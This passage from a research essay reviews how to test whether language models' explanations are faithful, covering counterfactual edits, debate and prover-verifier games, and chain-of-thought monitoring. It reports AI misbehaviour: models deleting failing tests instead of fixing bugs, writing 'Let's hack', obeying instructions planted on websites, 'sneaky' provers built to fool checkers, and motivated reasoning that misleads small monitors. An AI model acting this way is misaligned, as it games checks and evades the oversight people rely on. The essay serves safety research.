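On such arithmetic problems, the models reached the target answer on only 0% to 13% of their rewritten questions. This may reflect the models' arithmetic more than their self-knowledge, because the researchers asked for an answer without any working. The models did much better when they could still see the earlier conversation, including the target. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model went from 0% to 86%. It had probably taken the target from the conversation, a problem that also affects readers who see a full reasoning trace.

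With film reviews, six of the seven models reached the target label at least 84% of the time, but their successful rewrites typically changed between 42% and 76% of the text. Any competent writer can make a negative review positive by rewriting most of it, so success on this task is weak evidence that a model can identify the words that decided its original answer. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) also tested counterfactuals and two other kinds of explanation, and found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset.

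Mayne and colleagues had five reader models predict a model's answers to similar cases, which didn't require the model to rewrite anything. They also looked at which differences between the cases made an explanation more likely to mislead all five readers. When the task was to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead every reader if the person in the similar case had a different level of education. A change of sex, race or age made almost no difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggled to describe how they used the most relevant features, and weren't hiding a social bias.

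### Supplying the fact that a model said was missing

When a model says it rejected an option because some fact was missing, a researcher can add the fact and see whether the model changes its choice. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) used this test on open models that chose among four or six candidates with short profiles. The models then named a candidate they had ruled out and said what its profile lacked.

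In one case, the question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama 3.1 8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and rejected *The Hole in the Wall* on the grounds that the second film's profile didn't mention its director's death. Rastogi took a sentence about a director's death in 2010 from another candidate's profile, changed the film's name and added the sentence to the profile of *The Hole in the Wall*. The sentence was false, but that didn't matter for the test because the model's only stated objection was that the information was missing. When asked again, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence.

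Any added text might have drawn the model's attention to that film, so Rastogi also tried an irrelevant sentence of similar length, which claimed that the film was a season of Chilean football. The model kept its original choice, and did so again when Rastogi added either sentence to the profile of a third film that the model hadn't mentioned. The stated reason had apparently influenced the model, but it wasn't a good reason, since *The Hole in the Wall* was not one of the two films in the question.

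*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that random variation can look like an effect in tests of this kind, because a model may give different answers to identical inputs. Rastogi therefore made each model always pick its most likely next token. He also repeated every question unedited, and none of the 1,264 answers changed.

The table shows the results of three runs. The first and third used the same three small models, with four and six options respectively, and the second used three other models with four options. Each cell compares two edits on the same questions. For example, "25 to 7" means that only the first edit attracted the model in 25 cases and only the second did in 7, an odds ratio of 25/7, or 3.57. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for twelve comparisons.

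| Comparison | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, in the rejected profile | 25 to 7 (3.57)* | 10 to 6 (1.67) | 32 to 15 (2.13) |
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, in the third profile | 17 to 6 (2.83) | 13 to 4 (3.25) | 22 to 5 (4.40)* |
| Missing fact in the rejected or the third profile | 34 to 18 (1.89) | 15 to 18 (0.83) | 51 to 25 (2.04)* |
| Irrelevant sentence in the rejected or the third profile | 19 to 9 (2.11) | 11 to 9 (1.22) | 36 to 9 (4.00)* |

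In the first run, the model chose a profile more often when the missing fact was supplied than when an irrelevant sentence was added instead. The difference was small, at 18 cases in about 380 (roughly 5%), even though the odds ratio was 3.57 (95% interval 1.54 to 8.26). The effect was in the same direction in the other two runs but wasn't significant in either.

Rastogi designed the study mainly to detect the effect in the second row. If a model is really interested in when a director died, its interest in a third film should also increase when that film's profile gives a date. This was the planned comparison for the first run, but the result wasn't significant after correction (p = 0.24). It was significant in the third run, but only because of Mistral 7B. Without that model, p rose to 0.30.

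The strongest result involved an irrelevant sentence, not the missing fact. In the third run, adding this sentence to the rejected profile drew the model to that profile far more often than adding it to the third profile did (36 to 9, p = 0.0008). The rejected profile was usually the model's second choice, with more than twice the third profile's starting probability, so a small disturbance may have been enough to change the decision. Rastogi couldn't confirm this because nearly all the cases in which the two profiles had about equal starting probabilities came from one model.

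The location effect can't explain the 3.57, because both sentences went into the same profile. But in a simpler experiment that only added the missing fact, some of these switches would have looked like evidence that the stated reason mattered.

The fact and the irrelevant sentence also differed in other ways, including how fluently they read. Among the third of cases where they were most similar in fluency, the odds ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant. Rastogi also found that the program that read the models' answers sometimes recorded the option a model had just rejected. This error affected 17.1% of the responses that could be checked, and without the correction the study would have reported six significant effects instead of four. Even without these problems, the result would show only that supplying the fact can change a new decision, not that its absence caused the original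 one.

A contrastive reason is easier to test than a general one because it identifies what to look for and what to change. Reading the profile is enough to check "the profile doesn't mention the director's death", but not "this film fits best". A contrastive reason can still be false. In about 32% of the rejections that named a specific gap, the profile already contained the information the model had called missing. The rate was almost the same whether the model volunteered the reason or Rastogi asked for it.

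## Methods that compare the case for each possible answer

A model asked why it chose one answer over another may write a good case for its choice without trying to write one for the alternative. Several methods run a swapped-answer test on each new question, in which a model defends every possible answer and a reader, usually another model, compares the cases.

### An explanation for every label

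Kumar and Talukdar (2020) built such a system, *NILE*, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The possible labels are "follows", "contradicts" and "neutral".

1. Three copies of GPT-2 each learn from human explanations for one label. Given a new pair of sentences, each copy writes an explanation for its own label, whether or not that label is right.
2. A classifier reads the sentences with each explanation in turn and scores how well they fit together. The label with the highest score wins.

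This system chose the right label for 90.7% of test pairs. A comparable classifier that picked the label directly from the sentences, then fetched the matching explanation, got 91.5%. The gap was wider on text from sources that neither had trained on, where the system got 72.9% and the classifier got 79.3%.

Kumar and Talukdar tested whether the choice of label depended on the explanations by removing them. Accuracy fell to 33.8%, about what guessing among three labels would give. The design guaranteed this result because the explanation is the only input that differs from one label to the next. Without explanations, all three labels get the same score.

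A better test replaced each explanation with a random one for the same label but a different pair of sentences. In a version of the system with no special training against shortcuts, accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%. Human explanations for a given label tend to share phrasing, which GPT-2 had copied. The classifier could therefore recognize the label from the phrasing and judge the sentences by itself, a form of label leakage.

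The researchers then added training examples in which the classifier had to score the real explanation above explanations taken from other pairs. After this training, random explanations lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 35.3%.

The final classifier depends on the explanation matching the sentences it classifies, but it may not be evaluating the arguments. An explanation taken from another sentence pair usually mentions different people and objects, and the extra training had taught the classifier to reject such mismatches. A harder test would replace a sound explanation with a bad one about the same sentences. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that their system may have learned other shortcuts.

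### Choosing words that depend on the answer

NILE compares finished explanations, whereas Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, make the comparison while the model is still writing. They wanted a large model to write rationales for known right answers, so that a small model could learn from them. But in a sample of 100 such rationales written by GPT-3, 42% added nothing to the question and 37% didn't justify the answer. In one example, a model asked to explain why someone with back pain wouldn't enjoy picking strawberries wrote that the back is part of the body and is not a fruit.

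A model normally writes whichever token is most probable. Wang and colleagues also consider how much more probable a token t is when the prompt contains the right answer a* than when it contains a wrong answer a′:

> G(t) = log( P(t | q, a*, text so far) / P(t | q, a′, text so far) )

At each step, the model writes the token t that maximizes log P(t | q, a*, text so far) + G(t), where q is the question.

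Suppose a model is explaining why the water level in the lock falls. It has written "On the bottom, the iron pushes aside", and the next word could be "water" or "less". This example uses invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Next word | Probability given "falls" | Probability given "stays the same" | G | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "water" | 50% | 50% | 0 | −0.69 |
| "less" | 30% | 5% | 1.79 | 0.59 |

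"Water" is more probable than "less", but it is just as probable when the model generates a rationale for the other answer, so the method picks "less".

Summing G over a whole rationale gives log( p(r|x,y) / p(r|x,y′) ), the weight of evidence from the odds form, but with the writer's probabilities in place of the reader's. The writer's probabilities describe what the model would write to defend each answer, which may have little to do with which answer is right. Leakage also raises G. The word "falls" would get a very high G because a model defending "stays the same" would rarely write it.

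Wang and colleagues report that their rationales scored higher on LAS, but this result is hard to interpret because the formula they give is the plain simulatability gain, without the adjustment for leaks. Their human evaluation is more convincing. Annotators judged that 63% of the new rationales supported the answer, compared with 48% of ordinary ones, though the annotators agreed with each other only moderately. For the strawberry question, the new rationale was that the spine has to support the body.

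The large model also wrote rationales for wrong answers, and the small model learned to give the wrong answer when given one. Its answers then followed its own rationales more closely, with about the same accuracy. This makes the rationales more faithful but no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, because a model trained to follow any rationale will also follow a bad one.

### Justifying every candidate before stating confidence

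Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Think Twice Before Trusting*, use competing justifications to decide how far to trust an answer that a model has already given. They argue that a model trusts its own answer too much if it never considers the others. Their method has two steps:

1. Ask the model to justify each possible answer separately, as if that answer were correct.
2. Put all the justifications in one prompt and ask for the most likely answers, with a probability for each. The probability of the original answer is the model's confidence in it. Repeat this with the justifications in different orders and take the average.

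The researchers tested GPT-3.5 on six datasets. In the table, AUC is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one. The first column of results is for the same kind of confidence prompt without justifications.

| Dataset | Confidence prompt alone | Best earlier method | All answers justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.828 | 0.877 | 0.879 |
| Product reviews (Flipkart) | 0.793 | 0.795 | 0.813 |
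| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 0.636 | 0.690 | 0.779 |
| The same task, with misleading word overlap (HANS) | 0.533 | 0.719 | 0.699 |
| General commonsense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.694 | 0.818 | 0.835 |
| Physical commonsense (PIQA) | 0.768 | 0.879 | 0.834 |

Justifying every answer beat the plain confidence prompt on all six datasets and the best earlier method on four. On the other two, averaging over several wordings of the prompt did better, and combining it with the justifications did better still.

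When Li and colleagues replaced the justifications with the same number of ordinary reasoning traces, AUC fell on every dataset, for example from 0.779 to 0.671 on SNLI, so the improvement didn't come simply from giving the model more to read. The order of the justifications also had a large effect. When the researchers didn't shuffle them, AUC on film reviews dropped to 0.759, worse than with no justifications.

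The gain also varied by dataset for a second model, GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu. The justifications raised its AUC from 0.654 to 0.820 on HANS and from 0.811 to 0.833 on Flipkart, but only from 0.723 to 0.725 on CommonsenseQA, where an earlier method reached 0.831.

Two studies from 2026 suggest why considering the alternatives might help. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense asked six open models how confident they were in each option of four-option questions, one option at a time. Only one option can be right, so the four figures should add up to 100%. When the prompt presented each option as the model's own answer, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. When it presented each option as the user's answer, the total was between 135% and 243%.

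Suppose a model reports 75% confidence in its answer but would also report 50% for each of the three alternatives. The total is 225%, and scaling it to 100% reduces the model's confidence in its answer to 33%. Someone who asks only about the model's answer would see only the 75%.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, found that a model's confidence in a wrong answer depends on how plausible the answer is. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B wrong answers to 1,929 trivia questions. Its average confidence was 0.06 for unrelated answers, 0.12 for answers that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 0.31 for plausible ones. It accepted 2%, 11% and 31% of them as correct, respectively. When the model replaced one of these answers with its own, the new answer was right at least 83% of the time, so it could often give a better answer than the one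 it was judging.

Neither study tested whether writing a case for each answer corrects the inflated confidence. Their results suggest that a comparison is most needed when the wrong answers are plausible.

### One advocate or two

A person can also act as the judge. In *consultancy*, one model argues for an answer the researchers assigned to it, and the judge decides whether to believe it. In *debate*, two models argue for different answers and the judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and the proposal rests on the assumption that the truth is easier to defend than a lie.

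Early experiments with human writers were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. They hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers and support each argument with up to three excerpts from the story. Then 194 crowd workers had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. All could look at the story. Some also saw the excerpts for both answers, and others saw the excerpts and the arguments.

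The excerpts made the workers more accurate, but the arguments gave no further benefit. Accuracy was highest with the excerpts alone. In a survey afterwards, a quarter of the workers said they had mistrusted the arguments.

One possible explanation was that the writers had worked independently, so neither argument pointed out the flaws in the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also chose 16 of the more accurate judges from a pilot study and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Judges with the story and excerpts were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5% of the time, and abstained the rest of the time. With the arguments and rebuttals as well, judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. These differences weren't statistically significant.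 In a rated sample, the arguments for right answers were better on average, but that didn't help the judges.

An accurate excerpt can mislead when it fits both answers. For example, one question was whether an alien ship's main concern was to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters or to bounty hunters. The writer defending the bounty hunter answer quoted the ship as saying that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and argued that this was typical of bounty hunters. The rebuttal was that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but nobody can confirm that from a few excerpts.

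Two years later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debate did help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, they used questions from the same collection but had language models do the arguing. The judges never saw the story. The debaters could quote from it, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Consultants had the same quotation tool and argued for right and wrong answers equally often.

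| What the judge had | Human judges' accuracy | Model judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

The human judges came close to the 89% that people in an earlier study scored with the full text, although Khan and colleagues expect that people reading the full text would have scored higher than 89% on this selection of questions. When the researchers kept only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, which covered 65% of the questions, the judges' accuracy rose to 94%. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference.

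Khan and colleagues also made the arguing models more persuasive, mainly by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made the model judges more accurate in debates, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. It made the judges less accurate in consultancies, because the consultants improved more at defending wrong answers.

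### Why debate helped in one study and not the other

Much of the difference between the two results comes from what each study compared debate with. Parrish and colleagues gave the comparison group excerpts for both answers and some time with the story, so they measured only what the arguments added. The comparison group in Khan and colleagues' study saw only the question. The rise from 60% to 88% therefore reflects both the arguments and the quotations, and Parrish and colleagues had already found that excerpts help.

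Comparing debate with consultancy is fairer, because both included quotations. But when a consultant defends a wrong answer, nobody wants to quote the passages that support the right one. The judges' mistakes fit this explanation. In consultancies, their most common mistake was failing to get the crucial quotations out of a consultant defending a wrong answer. In debates, it was believing the wrong side after the debater with the right answer argued weakly, usually because of badly chosen quotations.

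The studies differed in other ways too. Parrish and colleagues limited each written argument to 500 characters, while Khan and colleagues ran three-round debates and had their judges practice for weeks.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares debate with three kinds of consultancy, using a language model as the judge. The comparison helps separate the benefit of hearing both sides from the benefit of debate. In single consultancy, the judge hears one consultant. In ensembled consultancy, the judge hears a consultant for each answer separately and gives a verdict each time, and the researchers combine the verdicts. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' arguments together, but neither consultant has seen the other's.

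| Format | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat single consultancy by 9 points on both the easy and the hard questions. Double consultancy, in which judges read a case for each answer, achieved 8.7 of those points on the easy questions and 5.3 on the hard ones, so most of the benefit came from reading both cases. Rebuttals may not explain the rest, because judges were just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, as after two-turn debates. Training models to win debates may instead have taught them to write more informative arguments.

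Kenton and colleagues, whose judge was equally convinced by right and wrong answers when the model chose which to defend, tried debate on a wider range of tasks. When answers were assigned, debate beat consultancy on every task. Judges also did better with debate than alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed on tasks where the debaters had no extra information.

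### Training a checker on misleading solutions

Another approach is to train the judge, as Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did in 2024 with a *prover-verifier game* on grade-school mathematics problems. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A larger model, the prover, writes the solutions. It earns a reward when the verifier accepts a right solution it wrote as a "helpful" prover or a wrong one it wrote as a "sneaky" prover. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

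The sneaky prover is a swapped-answer test that gets harder each round. A verifier that has seen only unintentional mistakes may do well because those mistakes are easy to spot, but this verifier has to reject wrong solutions that a model wrote specifically to fool it. In likelihood-ratio terms, the training aims to lower the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong solutions, even when the prover is optimized to raise it.

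During training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover solved more problems. People checking solutions under time pressure also became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate on the sneaky prover's, so what the sneaky prover learned from trying to fool a small model also worked on people. The method needs problems with known answers, because both the verifier's training and the prover's rewards depend on whether a solution is right.

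### Recording the evidence before the verdict

A judge can rationalize too, by picking a side first and finding reasons afterwards. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried to prevent this in language models that compare two summaries of a document. Their method, Proof-Before-Preference, has three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, citing specific passages. It may not give a verdict yet.
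2. The notes are now fixed, and the judge uses only these notes to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
3. The judge adds up the scores, names the better summary or declares a tie, and justifies the verdict from the notes.

Most of the tests used pairs of summaries with the same content but different wording. The researchers labeled one as the work of a language model and the other as the work of older software, then told the judge that the labels were the wrong way round. Five small models changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases when they gave them directly, but in only 5% to 22% when they recorded their evidence first.

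Models that had to reason about the same four criteria before giving a verdict, but without committing to any notes, changed their verdicts almost as often as models that answered directly. They were also the most easily influenced of all the models when the researchers padded one summary with redundant text.

However, the summaries in these pairs were equally good, so the correct verdict was a tie. Without labels, the models that recorded evidence first declared a tie in 82% to 94% of cases, while those that answered directly almost never did. A judge that always declared a tie would never change its verdict and would look perfect on this test. Tapwal and colleagues show that their method makes judges less responsive to irrelevant labels, but this test does not show whether the method also helps them find the better of two unequal summaries or the right one of two answers.

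### When every case is equally convincing

All these methods work only if the reader can detect some difference between the case for the right answer and the case for a wrong one. If a writer argues equally well for every answer, and the reader can judge only how convincing each argument is, then each argument has a likelihood ratio of 1, as does the whole set, and comparing them provides no evidence for any answer. The same limit applies to explanations that argue both for and against a single answer.

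Comparing the arguments becomes useful once the reader can check some of their claims. Suppose two answers are equally likely and their arguments are equally convincing, so the reader can only guess unless a check exposes a false claim in the argument for the wrong answer. If checks do this for 30% of questions, the reader gets those right along with half of the other 70%, for an accuracy of 65%. If they do it for 80% of questions, accuracy is 90%.

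Khan and colleagues recognize that their result depends on verified quotations. Without them, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and a judge who hadn't read the real story couldn't tell. They expect other subjects to need other kinds of evidence, such as experimental data in physics. Some of what a model learned in training may have no source it can quote.

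Verifying a quotation proves only that the words are in the text. The alien ship's remark about its masters and the statement that nothing has flowed in or out of the lock would both have passed this check, but they would still fail the fixed-rationale test. Anyone can test the lock question directly by floating a small cup of coins in a jug of water, marking the level, tipping the coins into the water, and checking the level again.

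## What the test means for monitoring reasoning traces

A *monitor* is a model or person that reads another model's output, and often its reasoning trace, to find misbehavior. For example, it might check whether a coding model fixed a bug or just deleted the test that exposed it. Like any reader of a rationale, a monitor has to judge how often a trace like the one it is reading would come with an unacceptable action.

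### A record or an argument

Suppose a model deletes a failing test and writes in its trace, "The fix is hard, so I'll delete the test." A monitor can use this as a *record* of what the model considered. Another model also deletes a test but gives an *argument* that the deletion was acceptable, writing in its trace that the user would want the test removed because it checks outdated behavior.

The swapped-answer test is mainly relevant to traces that argue for an action. A model that can justify any action will also justify deleting a software test that mattered, so its justification is little evidence that the deletion was harmless. But an admission of wrongdoing is informative even from such a model, because models rarely write one when they have done nothing wrong.

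As an invented example, suppose 1% of a model's actions are violations, and the trace contains an open admission for 30% of the violations and 0.1% of the acceptable actions. An admission then has a likelihood ratio of 300, which raises the probability of a violation from 1% to 75%. A trace without an admission has a ratio of only 0.7 (70% divided by 99.9%), which lowers the probability from 1% to 0.7%. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly conclude from their reversed questions that traces are better suited to flagging unreliable outputs than to certifying correct ones.

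### Running the same monitor with and without the trace

To measure what a trace contributes, an examiner can run the same monitor on the same actions, once with the trace and once without it. The examiner then compares the two runs on the share of violations the monitor misses and the share of acceptable actions it flags.

In this invented example, a model takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are violations.

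| | Without the trace | With the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 80% | 70% |
| Acceptable actions flagged | 5% | 2% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 16 | 35 |
| Flags that are correct | 80 of 575 (14%) | 70 of 268 (26%) |
| Violations missed | 20 | 30 |

The trace makes the monitor's flags more reliable, but the monitor misses more violations. Using the trace avoids 297 false alarms but misses 10 more violations, so it is worthwhile only if missing a violation does less harm than about 30 false alarms. Overall accuracy hides this trade-off because it rises from 94.9% to 97.7%, and a monitor that never flagged anything would score 99%.

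The trace may also have only made the monitor more lenient. To check, the examiner can lower the monitor's threshold for flagging until it again flags 5% of acceptable actions. If it now catches more than 80% of violations, the trace contains useful information. The examiner could also flag an action whenever either version of the monitor does, which would catch at least 80% of violations and flag at most 7% of acceptable actions.

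### Model judges that read the reasoning

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) makes this comparison for wrong answers instead of misbehavior. Ten models judged whether other models' answers were correct, with and without seeing the reasoning that led to them. The judges had to give their verdicts without reasoning first.

The table covers 500 simple factual questions. Tu and colleagues report errors as shares of all answers, so the figures here are recalculated as shares of the wrong answers or of the right answers. The first model in each row wrote the answer and the second judged it.

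| Writer and judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Right answers accepted | Likelihood ratio of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, judged by Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 1.7 → 1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, judged by GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% | 2.9 → 2.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 3.2 → 7.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, judged by Qwen3-8B | 23% → 91% | 74% → 98% | 3.3 → 1.1 |
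| DeepSeek-V3.1, judged by GPT-4o | 17% → 87% | 94% → 97% | 5.5 → 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% → 63% | 92% → 78% | 7.9 → 1.2 |

When the small model Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, the effect of showing the reasoning depended on the judge. Qwen3-8B itself accepted nearly every answer once it saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became much stricter and rejected many right answers, but the answers it accepted were more likely to be right. When the stronger model DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, seeing the reasoning made all three judges much worse at judging them. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong.

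A judge can't easily check facts it doesn't know, but weak judges also did badly on competition mathematics, where they could in principle check the steps. On a set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers, Qwen3-8B accepted 53% of the wrong ones without seeing the reasoning and 84% with it. GPT-4o accepted 1 of the 70 wrong answers without the reasoning and 6 with it.

The judges also reacted to how smoothly the reasoning read. In another test, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as the number of bones in an adult skeleton, at the start of each trace. The share of answers that GPT-4o accepted fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. Putting the same statements at the end lowered it only to 39.2%.

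A monitor's verdict can also depend on whether it has been shown the correct answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and Mackay (2026) had eight models look for errors in reasoning traces. Showing the models a trusted correct answer made them much better at flagging traces that ended in a wrong answer, but didn't measurably help them find reasoning errors in traces that ended in the right one.

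The researchers then kept each trace the same and changed the answer they presented as trusted. When they replaced the true answer with the trace's own wrong conclusion, the share of flawed traces that the monitors flagged fell by 66 percentage points. When they showed a false answer alongside sound traces, the share flagged rose by 58 points. In 83% of those new flags, the monitor marked a step in the middle of the trace as wrong, giving a reason for the verdict that the false answer had suggested. A company that tests its monitor with an answer key in view may therefore overestimate how well the monitor checks reasoning.

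### Models trained toward opposite preferences

Training can give a model an answer to defend, as the examiner does in the swapped-answer test. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained copies of one small model, Llama 3 8B, to have different preferences. One copy learned to recommend safe options and another to recommend risky ones. A third learned to prefer a small reward now, and a fourth a larger reward later. The training rewards depended on the recommendation and its formatting, not on the quality of the reasoning.

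Howe and Carroll then gave each copy a list of principles that called for the opposite choice. As training progressed, all four copies followed the principles less often, and in their traces they increasingly argued that the principles supported the choice they had learned to make. For example, one copy told to favor long-term benefit took the immediate reward, reasoning that it might not need the later one in a year. Copies of the same starting model also learned to argue for either caution or risk when their instructions called for the opposite.

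Howe and Carroll call this *motivated reasoning* and distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning. A trace can accurately record how the model reached its decision and still mislead a monitor if the reasoning was biased toward a conclusion.

A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, recognized the pattern fairly well. It rated traces from 1 (genuine reasoning) to 5 (fully motivated), and its ratings were within one point of a researcher's in 46 of 50 cases. When it acted as the monitor, seeing the trace made it approve at most 2 of about 60 responses that it would otherwise have correctly flagged. The traces misled small monitors more easily, and increasingly so as training went on. Howe and Carroll note that companies usually prefer small monitors because they are faster and cheaper.

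These counts include only the cases where the trace made the monitor worse. Howe and Carroll don't report how many violations the trace helped it catch or how many false alarms it prevented, so the net effect is unknown. They also ran each experiment only once. In the main version, they asked the models for their preferred answer before having them work through the principles. Without that question, the models usually followed the principles more often, though compliance still tended to fall during training.

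### The case for monitoring

The best-known defense of monitoring is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by about 40 researchers, many of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The paper gives two reasons why traces may reveal misbehavior.

Models tend to think out loud even when they don't have to. Models that exploited a flaw in a test or obeyed instructions planted on a website have written things like "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". These statements are records of what the model was doing, so they are just as valuable however persuasive other traces are, but nothing guarantees that a model will write them.

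The other reason is that models need to write out their reasoning for tasks that are hard enough. Nearly all leading models are *transformers*, which process each token through a fixed number of layers. Results from a later layer can't return to an earlier one except through the text the model writes. A long chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the trace, which serves as working memory. Korbak and colleagues expect that many of the most severe harms, such as an AI system sabotaging its developers' work, would require this kind of reasoning.

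This is also a reason to expect that a trace the model needs would be hard to write for a wrong conclusion. Suppose a model can multiply two long numbers only by writing out the steps. A trace that reaches the wrong product must contain a false step or a conclusion that doesn't follow, and a reader who checks every line will find it. The argument that nothing has flowed in or out of the lock needs no false step to support a wrong answer, because it doesn't calculate the water level.

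In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) found a similar difference between tasks. They trained small models to rely on answers suggested by the user, then tested whether monitors could tell when a suggestion had changed the answer. On arithmetic problems, the written steps often didn't match the suggested answer, and monitors that read the steps could do as well as one that read the model's internal activations. Traces were less useful on commonsense questions, where many arguments can support the same answer.

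But a model's answer can depend on a trace that is incorrect. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to grade-school math problems often came with invalid traces, especially on harder problems. A monitor may therefore be reading an invalid derivation even when the model couldn't have answered without it.

### Measuring monitorability

Researchers at OpenAI define *monitorability* as how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen property of a model's actions, such as whether the model cheated or whether a hint influenced it. A trace can be useful by this standard without fully describing the model's computation. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, OpenAI found in its evaluations that most current frontier models are fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable.

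Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, built on OpenAI's method to test whether needing a trace makes it reliable. In one task, a model had to choose among ten thyroid diagnoses based on a patient's record. The researchers deleted one fact from the record, such as the patient's sex, and measured how much less often the model gave the correct diagnosis:

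> minimum influence = (rate with the fact − rate without it) / rate with the fact

If the model gives the correct diagnosis 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the fact must have influenced at least 20% of the correct diagnoses. The monitorability score compares this with how often the traces present the fact as a reason:

> monitorability = share of traces that use the fact as a reason / minimum influence

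The score can't exceed 1. In the example, if only 5% of the traces for correct diagnoses use the fact as a reason, the score is 0.25.

To make sure the traces were necessary, Bürger and colleagues also calculated the score using only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a trace, so the diagnosis can't have been fixed before the model started writing. Even so, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct diagnoses, and a note about the drug thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never presented either as a reason, so both scores were close to zero.

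This weakens the claim that a necessary trace is a reliable one, but it doesn't refute the narrower argument about long calculations. A fact can bias a diagnosis slightly without requiring any reasoning steps of its own. Bürger and colleagues still expect monitoring to work when the misbehavior itself requires enough consecutive reasoning steps. They tested only harmless influences and models with at most 31 billion parameters.

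### What skeptics dispute

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez and colleagues argue that nobody should treat a trace as an explanation of a model's behavior without further checks. In one of their examples, a self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, and according to the trace there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers who trusted the trace would look for the wrong fault.

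The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is an author of both. Korbak and colleagues accept that traces are incomplete and that a harmless-looking one isn't strong evidence of safety. Barez and colleagues recommend continuing to use traces for monitoring, and object mainly to relying on a trace without verifying it.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes studies that found one kind of evidence without the other. In one, a monitor could tell whether an appeal to authority had changed a model's answer, but seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism. In another, on software security flaws, researchers found relevant information inside the model that influenced its output, but the monitor did no better than always guessing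 the most common category, even when it could see the correct answer.

### Penalizing what a model writes

If a trace reveals misbehavior, developers may be tempted to penalize the model for writing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning the reward without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

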